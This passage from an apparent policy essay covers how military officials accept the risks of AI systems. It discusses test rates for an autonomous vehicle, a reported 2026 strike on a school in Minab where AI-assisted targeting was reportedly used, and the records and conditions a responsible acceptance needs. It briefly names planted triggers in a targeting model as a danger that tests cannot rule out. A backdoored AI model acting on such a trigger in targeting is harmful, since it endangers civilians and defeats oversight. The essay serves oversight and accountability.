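But whether a delay is justified depends on how many lives it would save or lose. Suppose ambushes kill three drivers a year, and the vehicles in Example A would prevent those deaths but kill one pedestrian every two years. A six-month delay would lead to a net 1.25 more deaths. It would be worth it if the extra tests led to a fix that cut pedestrian deaths to one every ten years, which would save four lives over a decade, but not if they led to no improvement. The Army could avoid much of this dilemma by first using the vehicles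 on routes closed to pedestrians and testing them elsewhere in the meantime.

The argument also depends on the new system working, which is what the tests are meant to determine. A risk is "calculated" in Duffey's sense only if someone has done a calculation like this one, which requires failure rates.

Kane and Chaudhry want the military to adopt AI widely and welcome the removal of many old barriers. They object that the Pentagon sped up adoption without building the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They would speed up security accreditation, which determines whether software is safe for the network, and keep a separate check of whether the model does its job. In their view, a model that has passed accreditation but has no demonstrated accuracy against human analysts "has no business in a targeting cell". They want Congress to fund independent testing at universities and federally funded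 research centers.

The staff in Example B might need twelve weeks to assess and accept a new version, which is hard to reconcile with the 30-day rule. The department could meet the deadline by making the new version available for drafting memos while the targeting staff stays on the version it has tested. If leaders expect every user to switch at once, the official who signs for the targeting system will have to accept the risk without a finished assessment.

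### The Minab school strike

During the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed 156 people, including 120 children, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The military used AI in the campaign to synthesize intelligence, help prioritize targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Central Command reportedly used Claude, through Palantir's Maven platform, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. These reports do not establish that AI played any part in the choice of the school.

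The cause remains in dispute. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the evidence so far pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

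Some of these explanations could be true together. If a database still listed a school as a military building, a model could repeat the entry accurately, and an officer who trusted the model's neat summary might not check the date. An investigator would need records to tell whether that happened at Minab or whether the model played no part:

| Question after a strike | Record that could answer it |
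|---|---|
| Did the model propose or rank the building, and on what information? | A log of inputs, outputs and the model's version |
| Did any database identify it as a school at the time? | Copies of the entries as they stood that day |
| Did anyone receive a warning, and how long did the review take? | Messages and time-stamped review logs |
| Had this version made similar mistakes in tests? | The test report, with results by condition |
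| Who accepted the risk, and for what use? | The signed acceptance and the configuration behind it |

Amodei's statement suggests that the government can't count on a vendor for the first of these records. A vendor may not be able to see what its model does on a classified network, so the military has to keep the log itself. The fourth record would show whether an error was foreseeable, but Kane and Chaudhry warn that no such record would exist for a mistaken strike in this war.

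### Conditions for a responsible decision

Neither MIL-STD-882E nor the 2020 instruction requires everything that a responsible acceptance seems to need. An official who signs for a purchased model should be able to show that:

- The acceptance covers one version of the model, one task and stated conditions, and lapses if any of them changes.
- The program has measured how often the whole system fails, using data the vendor hasn't seen, or has shown that the harm stays within limits even if the model always fails.
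- Someone set the highest tolerable rate of harm before the test results came in.
- The file lists what the program doesn't know about the model, what each gap could hide and why nobody has filled it.
- People who don't answer to the program's leaders have checked the evidence.
- Someone has spoken for everyone exposed to the risk, including civilians.
- The official has compared the system with realistic alternatives, including a narrower use and a later start.
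- The program keeps the records an investigation would need, and a named person has the authority to stop the system.

The independent check is probably the hardest condition to meet. The Department of Defense requires a team from outside the program's chain of command to assess technical risk on its largest programs before major decisions. Neither example is likely to be large enough for this requirement to apply. But a program manager can ask the department's research and engineering office for an assessment, and an official could refuse to sign until the manager has asked for one.

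In Example A, the Army could meet these conditions by changing how it uses the vehicle. Suppose it adopts Starr's limit. If each soldier encounters the vehicle ten times a year and every collision is fatal, the vehicle can fail to stop no more than once in 100,000 encounters, and showing that would take about 300,000 clean passes. If fences cut the encounters to one a year and a lower speed makes only one collision in ten fatal, the vehicle can fail once in 1,000 encounters, which would take about 3,000 clean passes to show.

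If the program can't complete the code analysis that the design calls for, the component acquisition executive still has to accept a High risk. Accepting it would be reasonable given those 3,000 passes, the fences and the lower speed, even though nobody has seen the vendor's training data. The acceptance should cover only the weather in the tests, and the vehicle should stop in thick dust unless the Army has tested it there. It would not be responsible to let the same vehicle travel at full speed among troops with only the detector to stop it.

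In Example B, the targeting staff needs a narrower acceptance. Suppose, as before, that the model buries 8 percent of crucial reports and officers working alone overlook 30 percent. If the database search finds all but one in twenty of the missed reports in either case, the staff would miss two of every 500 crucial reports with the model and seven or eight without it. That is a good reason to use the model if the practice cases resemble real ones.

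The risk acceptance should specify a fixed model version, require the search before every recommendation, and list planted triggers as a danger that the tests can't rule out. It should also include the views of the department's civilian harm specialists, because the user representative speaks for the officers. If the vendor won't keep the version fixed or give notice of changes, the official should not let the ranking decide what officers read.

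Even a good risk acceptance can fail if operations move too fast for the search. If an officer needs five minutes to read the reports on one building, 1,000 proposed targets in a day would take about 83 hours of reading, or more than eight hours each for ten officers. Kane and Chaudhry report that Project Maven claims to have since reached 5,000 targets in one day, which would take more than fifty officers. The acceptance should therefore cap daily targets at the number the staff can check.
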